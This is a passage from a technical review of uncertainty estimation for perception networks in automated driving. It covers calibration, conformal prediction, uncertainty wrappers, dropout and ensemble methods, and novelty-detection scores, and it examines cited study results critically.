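Calibration can also vary with an object's position and size. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) measures this with the detection calibration error (D-ECE), which can bin boxes by score, horizontal and vertical centre position, width and height. Five bins for each of these five quantities give 3,125 bins, many of which will hold few boxes or none. According to the paper, the calibration goal in safety-critical applications depends on the assurance case. In automatic braking, for example, the scores of large boxes in the car's own lane matter more than those of small boxes on the pavement.

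Missed objects are a harder problem because they have no box and therefore no score. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians, and a detector draws 80 boxes with a score of 0.9 each, 72 of which each match a different pedestrian. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 72 is 90% of 80, but the other 28 pedestrians have no matching box, and no score threshold can flag them. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) similarly criticizes evaluations that count only correct and false boxes, because they ignore the detector's predictions of background. It also found that post-processing in one widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, turned underconfidence about objects into overconfidence. Developers therefore need to check the scores after post-processing, in the form the rest of the car will receive.

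In 2024, Kuzucu and colleagues returned to the problem of missed objects. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), they criticised the common practice of reporting D-ECE together with average precision because the two metrics use mismatched sets of detections, the results are sensitive to the score threshold, and missed objects are left out. They compared two methods under their own protocol. Cal-DETR builds calibration into the detector's training, while isotonic regression fits a rising step function from score to accuracy after training. Isotonic regression, the simpler method, did better by more than 7 points of D-ECE on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. Some earlier reports of progress may therefore have reflected the evaluation method more than better detectors.

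### Calibration when conditions change

Segmentation networks avoid part of this problem because they label every pixel. If the network misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian's pixels still get a label, such as "road", and a confidence score that a monitor can check. That score helps only if it falls when the network is wrong, including in conditions unlike those in the calibration data.

An experiment by Ovadia and colleagues made this a standard concern. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes, and fitted the temperature on ordinary validation images. They then tested the classifiers on images with 16 kinds of distortion, including noise and blur, at five intensities. This was covariate shift, because the distortions changed the images but not their correct labels.

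On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the median ECE across the distorted test sets from 0.127 to 0.049. But the upper quartile was still 0.180, so on a quarter of the distorted sets, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of at least 18 percentage points. On ImageNet, the median was 0.072 and the upper quartile 0.129. Temperature scaling still helped with distorted images, but the remaining error grew with the distortion. On a third task, predicting clicks on advertisements from partly scrambled data, it raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles were generally better calibrated than temperature scaling on the distorted images.

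These distortions were artificial, and none of the images were road scenes. De Jorge and colleagues took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, which shows European cities by day in mostly good weather, and tested them on street scenes from India (the IDD dataset) and on scenes with fog, rain, snow or darkness (ACDC). The newer networks were more robust to these changes than the older ones, but not significantly better calibrated. From Cityscapes to ACDC, the newer networks' segmentation error roughly doubled, while the calibration error of every network, measured relative to the best one on Cityscapes, rose about 40-fold.

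In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) tested corrections fitted on clean Cityscapes images. They averaged the outputs of several networks and applied a single temperature. They added noise, blur, brightness changes, compression or artificial fog to the test images. The table compares the calibration errors from the two studies.

| System | Ordinary Cityscapes images | Moderate shift | Strong shift |
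|---|---|---|---|
| One ConvNeXt network, without temperature scaling (de Jorge and colleagues) | 0.8% | 5.3% (India) | 20.1% (bad weather and night) |
| Averaged networks, without temperature scaling (Kirscher and colleagues) | 4.4% | 4.6% (mild corruption) | 8.7% (strong corruption) |
| The same averaged networks, with temperature scaling (Kirscher and colleagues) | 1.1% | 3.9% (mild corruption) | 6.2% (strong corruption) |

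The studies used different networks and shifts, so only the comparisons along each row and between the last two rows are fair. Temperature scaling improved the averaged networks' calibration in every condition, but even mild corruption more than tripled their calibration error, and strong corruption made it almost six times as large. A safety case that reported only the 1.1% would greatly overstate how well the scores match the network's accuracy in fog.

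Several newer methods adapt the correction to the input. De Jorge and colleagues first tried grouping the calibration images into clusters, each with its own temperature. This helped little unless the calibration set included images from the new conditions. Local temperature scaling, which uses a small extra network to compute a temperature for every pixel from the image and the logits, worked better. Even when fitted only on Cityscapes images, it clearly reduced the calibration error on ACDC, and for some segmentation models it beat a single temperature fitted on ACDC. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023) reports that another adaptive method, which takes into account how densely the training data cover the region around an input, consistently improved calibration on corrupted images.

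These methods are worth using, but the evidence for them comes mostly from familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions. *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022) found that calibration worsened more when the set of labels changed between datasets, which is more like encountering an overturned trailer than a foggy street.

Calibration can also make the perception output worse. Kirscher and colleagues tested some calibrators that can change which class has the highest probability. Under strong corruption, one of them relabelled 11.1% of pixels, and the Dice score, which measures how well predicted and true regions overlap, fell from 68.2% to 57.7%. Temperature scaling cannot change the highest-probability class, but a developer who chooses a more flexible calibrator has to repeat the perception tests with it in place.

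For F2, it matters most whether wrong outputs get lower confidence than right ones. With two classes, a single temperature never changes how outputs rank by confidence, so a threshold adjusted to flag the same number of outputs will flag the same ones. With more classes the ranking can change, but de Jorge and colleagues found that ordinary temperature scaling did not significantly improve the separation of right from wrong pixels. Local temperature scaling did improve it on ACDC. A lower ECE is therefore not enough to show that the monitor catches more errors.

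### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give a mathematical reason for some of this overconfidence. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

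As an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. The logits then change linearly with α. If they are 3α + 1 for one class and 2α + 5 for another, their difference is α − 4, so the confidence in the first class is 50% at α = 4, 99.8% at α = 10 and practically 100% at α = 20. Hein and colleagues prove that the confidence approaches 100% for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. Dividing the logits by a temperature makes the slopes less steep, but the confidence still approaches 100%.

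Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because pixel values have a fixed maximum and so cannot be scaled up indefinitely. But in experiments they found a similar problem within the valid pixel range. When they scaled up random noise and clipped it to that range, ordinary networks had more than 95% confidence in at least 98.7% of cases. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which has classes such as cats and trucks, had an average confidence of 80% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10 test images.

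They then trained networks to give low confidence on noise images, including noise altered to make confidence as high as possible. For the CIFAR-10 network, this cut average confidence on house numbers to 26%, but average confidence on photographs of classrooms went from 74% to 75%. Nobody could have known from the noise tests alone which unfamiliar images the network would become less confident about.

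A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class to the network, designed to dominate the others far from the training data. It proves that confidence in the original classes can then no longer become arbitrarily high, which removes the problem in the theorem. But a street with an overturned trailer shares most of its pixels with ordinary streets, so it may not be far from the training data in the sense the proof requires.

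A simpler limitation is that softmax values add up to 1 over the classes the network knows, leaving no probability for "none of these". In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) use the example of a classifier for cows and camels. A good classifier can divide the probability between the two when an image is too blurry to tell which animal it shows, but even a well-calibrated one has no way to recognise that neither label fits an image of a screwdriver. To address this, they add a separate score for how unusual the input is, which makes the monitor depend on a novelty detector.

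### Conformal prediction

Instead of a single label with a confidence score, conformal prediction gives a set of labels and a guaranteed bound on the probability that the set leaves out the right one. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe its coverage as finite-sample and distribution-free, meaning that the guarantee holds with a finite calibration set and doesn't require any assumption about the shape of the data distribution.

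A developer could apply the simplest version to the sign reader as follows:

1. Collect 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, compute 1 minus the softmax value of the correct label. A high result means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the 999 results from lowest to highest and take the 950th, because 95% of 999 + 1 is 950. Suppose that it is 0.92.
4. For a new image, output every label with a softmax value of at least 1 − 0.92 = 0.08.

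A clear sign may produce the set {50}, and a blurred one may produce {50, 80}, where the car can obey the lower limit. The set contains the right label with a probability of at least 95%. This holds even if the softmax values are not calibrated, although poor values tend to make the sets larger.

The proof requires the new image and the 999 calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. The new image's result is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. If the calibration images show clear days and the new one shows fog, the images are not exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds. A Chinese sign is a worse case, because its correct label is not on the network's list and so no prediction set can contain it.

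Even with exchangeable images, the 95% is an average over all signs. If 1% of signs are of a rare type, the sets could contain the right label for 96% of the other signs and for none of the rare ones, and overall coverage would still be just above 95%.

Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of error, including missed objects. *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?* (2026), a study of electricity networks, sets out the rule. The developer has a setting λ, and raising it never increases the loss, which lies between 0 and 1. They choose the smallest λ for which

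n ÷ (n + 1) × average loss on n calibration cases + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. A developer could define λ so that raising it lowers the detector's score threshold for boxes, and assign a loss of 1 to each scene in which a pedestrian has no box. With 999 scenes and α = 5%, the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most 4.9% of them. Unlike calibration, this rule accounts for pedestrians without boxes, though lowering the threshold also produces more false boxes.

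To meet a bound of α = 1 in 1,000, the detector must not miss a pedestrian in any of the 999 calibration scenes. Bloomfield and Littlewood's protection system needed 4,603 tests without a failure to give 99% confidence in a bound of the same size for the system under test. The conformal bound is instead an average over calibration sets and new scenes, so a developer with an unlucky calibration set may get a detector whose risk exceeds the bound.

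The electricity study also shows why the data used to rank the constraints must be kept separate from the data used to calibrate λ. With α = 5%, the method should have missed a relevant constraint in at most 5% of cases, but it missed one in 16.4% when the same data served both purposes. A driving developer could make a similar mistake by tuning a detector on the scenes reserved for calibration. Video frames from the same drive are also not independent examples of traffic, so it would be safer to sample whole drives.

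### Uncertainty wrappers

Uncertainty wrappers, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, treat a perception network as a black box and estimate the chance that its output is wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes the three sources of uncertainty that a wrapper separates: how well the network fits its task, the quality of the current input, and whether that input is within the network's intended scope.

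The first two go into a decision tree. For a sign reader, the tree might split test images by whether it was raining and then by whether the image is blurred, until each image is in a group, called a leaf, with others taken in similar conditions. The error rate in a leaf is the estimate for new images that fall into it. To avoid underestimating this rate, developers use an upper bound at a chosen confidence level, as *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) explains. For example, if a leaf holds 3,000 independent test images and the network read them all correctly, the 99% upper bound on its error rate is about 0.15%. With 300 images, the bound is about 1.5%. The estimate is therefore more cautious for conditions with little test data, as a safety case requires.

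A separate model estimates the chance that the input is out of scope. For a network trained on German signs, it could check the car's GPS position. If one assumes that every out-of-scope output is wrong, the two estimates combine as

total uncertainty = 1 − (1 − error bound in scope) × (1 − chance of being out of scope)

With an error bound of 0.15% and a 2% chance of being out of scope, the total is about 2.1%. Almost all of it comes from the chance of being out of scope, which is also the harder number to support. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) uses the example of a stop-sign detector for Germany, which may end up out of scope because the car crosses into France or Germany changes the design of its signs. Developers estimate how often the detector is out of scope from past vehicle locations, recorded images and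 the rate at which signs have changed, and can also draw on experts' judgement. The estimate rises with time since release. This is a sensible way to account for known changes, but it doesn't directly measure unknown ones.

The wrapper would still report low uncertainty if a trailer had overturned on a German motorway on a clear day, because the GPS position is in scope and the image belongs to a leaf with good weather and a low error bound. The graph of driving conditions that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance proposed has the same weakness.

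Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes a scope check that uses the images themselves. The developers added blur or fog to German traffic-sign images, divided them into 1,500 batches of 50, and measured how far each batch was from the training data and how many signs the network misread. They fitted a curve to these results to convert a new batch's distance into an uncertainty between 0 and 1. Batches of ordinary traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, and batches of house numbers between 0.88 and 1. In a second test with a person detector trained on COCO, batches from COCO scored at most 0.15 and batches from Cityscapes about 0.45. Fraunhofer IESE gives no detection accuracy for Cityscapes, so the second test shows that the check can tell the two datasets apart, but not that a higher score means more missed people.

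Because such a check works in batches, it suits gradual changes much better than sudden hazards. At ten images a second, a batch of 50 takes five seconds to fill, and a car at 60 km/h covers 83 metres in that time. In the pedestrian-crossing example under F4, perception, the monitor and planning together had 1.5 seconds. A sliding window would give a new score with every frame, but the first frames showing the trailer would be scored together with dozens of ordinary ones. In both of Fraunhofer IESE's tests, the novel batches contained only novel images.

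## Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles produce several answers for the same image and use the spread among them as an uncertainty score, instead of relying on the confidence of a single answer. Many different networks can fit the same training data about equally well. The data push these networks towards similar answers on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, where their answers may scatter and a monitor can flag the disagreement. For these methods, F1 depends on whether the answers scatter on the inputs that perception gets dangerously wrong.

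### Two ways to collect several answers

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the software sets a random share of the network's internal units to zero, which stops the units from relying too heavily on one another. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. For the sign reader, the procedure would be:

1. Train one network with dropout.
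2. Run it 20 times on each camera image, with a different random set of units at zero each time.
3. Average the 20 sets of softmax values, and take the class with the highest average as the label.
4. Measure how much the 20 answers differ, and raise a flag if the result crosses the threshold.

A deep ensemble replaces the 20 runs with several separate networks, often five. They usually share an architecture and training data, but each starts from different random weights and receives the training images in a different order. The car runs all of them on every image, and the averaging and flagging work as before. If the output is a number, such as a steering angle, the monitor can use the variance of the networks' outputs.

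### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights *w* instead of one fixed set. Training data *D* turn a prior distribution into a posterior, *p(w|D)*, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. The prediction for an image *x* is an average over all possible weights:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

If very different weights remain plausible, their predictions for *x* can differ widely, and this disagreement is the epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it with samples.

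Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that dropout supplies such samples. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that each random pattern of zeros amounts to drawing one set of weights from a simple distribution that approximates the posterior. The average of the runs approximates the Bayesian prediction, and their variance estimates its uncertainty. But all the samples lie close to the one solution that training found, so the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. The variance also depends on the dropout rate, and raising the rate usually increases it even when the training data stay the same.

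Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017 as a non-Bayesian method, and the Bayesian interpretation came later. Networks that start from different weights tend to end up in separate regions of weight space that fit the data well, with poor fits in between. Averaging the networks therefore approximates the Bayesian integral over several such regions, while dropout stays within one. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute much of the ensembles' better record to this difference, but note that the advantage shrinks once developers calibrate the individual networks.

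Neither interpretation provides a guarantee that a safety case could use. Five networks are a very small sample from a posterior that nobody can compute, and the theory does not bound how often all five will be wrong on the same input.

### Ambiguity and disagreement

For classification, a standard formula splits the uncertainty of the averaged answer into two parts. It uses entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely:

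H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a yes/no question has a maximum entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. For an ensemble,

entropy of the average answer = average entropy of the members' answers + disagreement

The entropy of each member's prediction represents aleatoric uncertainty. Disagreement between members represents epistemic uncertainty, and it is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. It measures how much one would learn about the prediction by finding out which member's weights were right.

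Suppose that three networks estimate the probability that the road ahead is clear:

| The three answers | Average answer | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

When all three networks output 0.5, the image may be too blurred to classify. Outputs of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 have the same average, but their disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. If an overturned trailer lies across the road and all three networks wrongly output 0.98, both parts of the uncertainty score are low and give no warning of the error.

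The answers 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 illustrate a criticism made by Wimmer and colleagues in 2023 and reported by Gillis and Trappenberg. One network favours "clear" and another favours "blocked", yet the measured disagreement is only 0.05 nats because each answer is so uncertain. Other researchers have proposed comparing the members in pairs. One such measure, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is more sensitive but has no upper limit, so a single near-zero probability can dominate it. A bounded version is more stable but less sensitive. None of these measures helps with the trailer, because they all compare the members' answers, which are identical in that case.

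It is also unclear how well the split works in practice. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call it a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model and its inputs. For example, a camera network may be unable to identify a half-hidden pedestrian, while a network that also receives lidar data could. Gillis (2026) computes the split in a way that requires less computation, but Gillis and Trappenberg acknowledge that this method has not yet been compared with the older measures on standard tests of distribution shift. A safety case should therefore not claim that a monitor detects a lack of knowledge merely because its formula has an epistemic term. It can claim that the monitor's score rises on certain kinds of error, if tests show that it does.

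### How networks come to make the same mistake

In 2020, a Tesla with Autopilot switched on drove into an overturned truck in Taiwan. Weiss and Tonella (2021) cite the crash in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* and say the training data probably contained too few overturned trucks. An ensemble of five networks trained on that data would have had the same gap in every member. If every truck in the data is upright, each network may learn to identify trucks by their wheels, whatever its initial weights. All five could then mistake the pale roof of a truck on its side for open sky.

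Adding more members would not fix this, but developers can vary the members more by mixing architectures or giving each member a different part of the data. Hodge and colleagues describe an ensemble of mixed architectures that outperformed its individual members. Splitting the data leaves each network with fewer images to learn from, and it cannot add a case the data lacks, such as a truck on its side. If the members are object detectors and all of them miss an object, there are no boxes to compare.

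Hein and colleagues' theorem about high confidence far from the training data also applies to each member of a ReLU ensemble. If all the members settle on the same class there, their disagreement approaches zero. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) offers a similar theoretical explanation for why a large family of uncertainty methods fails to detect OOD inputs reliably. It attributes the failure to the combination of ReLU units, the softmax function and the usual uncertainty measures, and illustrates it on synthetic data. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues, 2021) reports that neither Bayesian neural networks nor Monte Carlo dropout gave high uncertainty on OOD data in a two-dimensional toy problem. These results explain how agreement on an error can arise, but not how often it will happen on the road, because camera images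 are very different from the data used in both papers.

Dropout runs can also agree because the network is too large for its task. When Henne and colleagues applied Monte Carlo dropout to VGG16, a deep image classifier, the outputs hardly varied between runs on any of three datasets, even with more dropout layers. They suspect that the network had learned many redundant paths to the same output, so dropping some units made little difference. A developer should check for this before choosing a threshold, since an uncertainty score that barely varies cannot separate good outputs from bad ones.

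### Results on image classifiers

Henne and colleagues compared Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles with three methods that need only one run of the network. They tested them on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and 43 classes of German traffic signs. For each method, they varied the uncertainty threshold and plotted the remaining error rate against the remaining accuracy rate. Ensembles gave the best results on all three datasets. On the digits, a suitable threshold cut the remaining error rate from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with a slight loss of accuracy.

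Ensembles also needed fewer runs. Five networks worked well, seven were slightly better, and adding more brought no gain. Dropout needed 10 to 20 runs and improved slightly up to 100. But the test images came from the same datasets as the training images. In the speed-limit example, these results would support G2, which concerns familiar signs, but provide little evidence about G3.

Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2020) addressed G3 more directly in *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* They tested how well several uncertainty methods detect novel inputs to image classifiers, again using safety-related measures. The methods detected some of the novel inputs with an acceptable loss of overall accuracy. They concluded that current methods are not sufficient on their own for reliable OOD detection.

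Weiss and Tonella tested classifiers of digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, European traffic signs and ImageNet photographs on ordinary images and on corrupted images of the same classes. They set each threshold using only ordinary validation images, aiming for a false alarm rate of 1%, 5% or 10%. A developer would have to do the same, because they would not have representative unknown inputs.

Every method they tried either raised the accuracy of the outputs it left unflagged or left it unchanged. The size of the gain depended heavily on the threshold. The table gives their results for corrupted ImageNet photographs, averaged over eight pretrained networks that misclassified half of these images. The shares of errors caught are approximate values derived from the other figures.

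| Score | False alarm setting | Images left unflagged | Of these, misclassified | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence of one network | 1% | 79% | 39% | 38% |
| Average confidence over dropout runs | 1% | 79% | 39% | 38% |
| Disagreement among dropout runs | 1% | 93% | 48% | 11% |
| Softmax confidence of one network | 10% | 54% | 25% | 73% |
| Average confidence over dropout runs | 10% | 52% | 24% | 75% |
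| Disagreement among dropout runs | 10% | 58% | 33% | 62% |

At the 1% setting, the disagreement score missed about nine in ten errors. The 10% setting caught most errors, but at ten images per second it would produce about one false alarm per second in ordinary driving. Repeated dropout runs were almost no better at detecting errors than the confidence of a single run.

Traffic signs were easier. On corrupted signs, one network's confidence caught about 60% of the errors at the 1% setting and about 90% at the 10% setting. The corruptions added no new kinds of sign, so even the better figures do not apply to a Chinese sign or an overturned trailer.

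Weiss and Tonella also ranked 11 combinations of method and score. No combination was best in every case. On the three tasks where they trained ensembles, the ensemble's *variation ratio*, the share of members that voted against the final label, had the best average rank. Ensemble disagreement measured by mutual information came last.

A safety engineer should not adopt this ranking as it stands, because it weights accuracy on the unflagged images and the share of images left unflagged equally. On corrupted digits at the 10% setting, about 6% of all images were silent failures with the top-ranked variation ratio, compared with about 1% with the bottom-ranked disagreement score. The disagreement score ranked lower because it flagged many more images. Part of the difference comes from the thresholds, since the variation ratio takes only a few values and cannot match a chosen false alarm rate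 exactly. Weiss and Tonella sensibly advise developers to compare monitors on the system they will supervise.

### Predicting failures in a driving simulator

The strongest evidence for ensembles comes from a study of driving. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested whether uncertainty rises before a simulated car leaves the road. The car used DAVE-2, a small Nvidia network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. They trained their versions of the network on more than 32,000 images from sunny drives, and the car travelled at 30 mph.

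The test recordings contained 265 failures. Some happened in extreme conditions, such as night with snow, and others in milder rain, fog or snow. A third group happened in sunny weather, after researchers had deliberately introduced faults into the driving network. The monitor's score was the variance of the predicted steering angles. Grewal and colleagues set its threshold from the scores on sunny drives, so the monitor needed no examples of failures. They looked for flags one, two and three seconds before the car left the road.

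The study compared ensembles and dropout with two earlier monitors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle compresses and reconstructs each camera image and uses the reconstruction error as its score. ThirdEye uses maps of the image areas that most influence the driving network. The first two columns of results in the table are averages over all three groups and all three warning times.

| Monitor | Failures flagged | Flags that were correct | Failures flagged 3 seconds ahead in milder weather | Time per image |
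|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 70% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 96% | 79% | 79% | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 70% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 63% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 62% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 62% | about 105 times as long as an ensemble |

This is a good result for ensembles because the ensemble of five had flagged every failure in all three groups one second before it happened. The ensemble had never been trained on the weather in the test, used a threshold set on sunny drives, and needed little computation. The test also measured driving failures rather than just novelty, as F1 requires.

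One second may be too late, however, because a car at 30 mph needs about 2.4 seconds to stop at the braking rate in the earlier pedestrian-crossing example, 20 km/h per second. Three seconds ahead, the ensemble of five missed 30% of failures in the milder weather and the ensemble of ten missed 21%, while both flagged every failure in extreme weather. A car that only has to slow down or hand over control would need a different amount of time, which the safety case would have to state.

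False alarms also depended on the conditions. In extreme weather, only about 42% of the flags from the ensembles of five and ten were correct, though the ensemble of 50 raised no false alarms. These percentages depend on how many failures and ordinary stretches the test contained, so they cannot replace the flags per hour that F3 requires.

Grewal and colleagues reported each monitor at the threshold that worked best for it, which a developer could not know in advance. This probably matters little for the ensembles, since they did well at every threshold setting. The task is a more serious limit, because the car only had to stay in its lane on a closed track, and the unfamiliar inputs were changes in weather and light, not obstacles such as a trailer across the road. The monitors also ran on recordings, so their flags never changed what the car did, and F5 remained untested.

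### Whether the methods suffice at run time

Hodge and colleagues, citing Schwaiger and colleagues, consider these methods insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time. The evidence on unfamiliar objects is consistent with this judgment. Schwaiger and colleagues found only partial detection, and networks trained on the same data can easily make the same error.

The judgment seems too broad for unfamiliar weather. An ensemble of ten might be adequate if a hazard analysis required the monitor to flag three quarters of lane-keeping failures three seconds ahead in mild rain or fog, but the results of Grewal and colleagues would be evidence against using it if the requirement were 99%.

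Even a perfect score on their test would support only a modest claim. If a monitor flagged all 265 failures, and those failures were independent and representative, an assessor could claim with 99% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1.7% of such failures. This follows the same reasoning as Bloomfield and Littlewood's protection system example. Failures on a few simulated tracks are hardly independent, so the test would support a weaker claim than this.

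### Cost, delay and single-pass methods

An ensemble of five takes about five times the training, memory and computation of one network. Dropout needs only one trained network, but the car has to run it many times per image. Parallel hardware can shorten the delay, though Weiss and Tonella point out that a system with limited resources may not be able to run the copies at once. If one run of a large perception network took 50 milliseconds, twenty runs in sequence would take one of the 1.5 seconds available in the pedestrian-crossing example.

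The short times Grewal and colleagues measured come from a network of only about 4.7 megabytes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020) gives computational demands as the reason car perception usually relied on single networks at the time.

Ensemble members can share most of their weights to save computation. In a BatchEnsemble, all members use the same large weight matrices, and each adjusts them with a few numbers of its own. Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2026 finding by Zamyatin and colleagues that the members behave almost identically and detect OOD inputs poorly. They also report 2025 work by Kirsch suggesting that a similar loss of variety can occur in large models whose members are nominally independent. This variety is what makes ensembles useful, so developers should measure how often the members of a weight-sharing ensemble disagree.

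Other methods train a single network to output its own uncertainty. With *learned confidence*, one of the methods in Henne and colleagues' comparison, the network has an extra output *c* between 0 and 1. During training, the software mixes the network's answer *p* with the correct answer *y*:

adjusted answer = c × p + (1 − c) × y

A low *c* therefore brings the answer closer to the truth and reduces the ordinary training loss, but it adds a penalty of −ln c. The network does best if it lowers *c* only on images it would otherwise get wrong. Henne and colleagues found that this method, like ensembles, could reduce the remaining error considerably with only a moderate loss of performance. It worked much better in the deep VGG16 network than in a small one, the reverse of what they saw with dropout. But because *c* is a learned output, it is not guaranteed to fall when the network sees an object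 absent from training.

*Evidential deep learning* outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and a low total means high uncertainty. It performed so poorly on the German traffic signs that Henne and colleagues left those results out. Gillis and Trappenberg say the basic version tends to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data.

The netidee report *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detection* (2025), on an Austrian-funded project for small on-board computers, compared four uncertainty methods on six datasets, and the simplest performed best. As in Weiss and Tonella's results for single networks, more computation did not reliably produce a better monitor.

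The single-pass methods that Gillis and Trappenberg rate most highly measure distance or density. *Deep deterministic uncertainty* (DDU), for instance, fits a statistical distribution to the internal features that the network computes for the training images. A new image gets a high epistemic score if its features fall in a region with few training examples, while the entropy of the softmax output serves as the aleatoric score. The network must keep different inputs apart in its feature space, so developers constrain its layers during training.

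In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU and two related methods as comparable to deep ensembles for OOD detection on standard image datasets, though each needs only a single run. Most of the studies behind this rating date from 2020 to 2023, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that reliability varies with the architecture and training choices. DDU could flag the trailer even when five networks would agree that the road is clear, because it does not rely on disagreement between networks. But it could do so only if the trailer's features looked unusual, and the network learned those features from the same images, none of which showed a trailer on its side.

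## Novelty detectors

Deep deterministic uncertainty detects novelty from a network's features, here the outputs of the last layer before the logits. Other detectors use the logits, a reconstruction of the image, or a model of how the training images are distributed. In the table, a higher score means a more novel input, and an input passes if its score is below the threshold.

| Score | Inputs | Formula | An unknown input passes if |
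|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Logits | 1 − max pₖ | One known class clearly beats the rest |
| Energy | Logits | −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ) | Any logit is large |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features, class means μ_c and covariance Σ | Smallest value over classes of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) | Its features land near a class mean |
| Nearest neighbour | Features, stored training features | Distance from f to the k-th nearest training example | Its features land near training examples |
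| Reconstruction error | Image x and its copy x̂ | Average of (x − x̂)² over the pixels | The copy is accurate |
| Likelihood | Image, generative model | −ln p(x) | The model assigns it a high density |

### Scores from the network's output

Maximum softmax probability uses the ordinary confidence score to detect novelty. The energy score also depends on the size of the logits. The sign reader's logits of 6, 2 and 1 gave a confidence of 98%, and their energy is about −6.0. If an unfamiliar sign produced logits of 1, −3 and −4, the confidence would still be 98%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy would rise to about −1.0, so a threshold between the two values would flag the sign.

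Energy fails when an unfamiliar input produces large logits. In the earlier example of Hein and colleagues' theorem, both logits grow as the input moves away from the training data, so the energy falls without limit and the detector rates the input as increasingly familiar.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested output scores on 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet. At thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the scores also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. This rate, FPR95 with ordinary images as the positives, is called the miss rate below. The scores can also mark ordinary images as novel. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which lowers the network's confidence in any one label. The AUROC for separating such photographs from OOD images was only about 0.6. A crowded junction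 might produce false alarms for the same reason.

### Distances between features

To use the Mahalanobis distance, developers run the trained network on its training images and compute the mean features of each class. They also compute a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The detector then measures how far a new image's features lie from the nearest class mean, giving less weight to directions in which the training images' features vary a lot.

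Suppose that there are two independent features with variances of 4 and 1. The squared distance is

D² = (distance along the first axis)² ÷ 4 + (distance along the second axis)² ÷ 1

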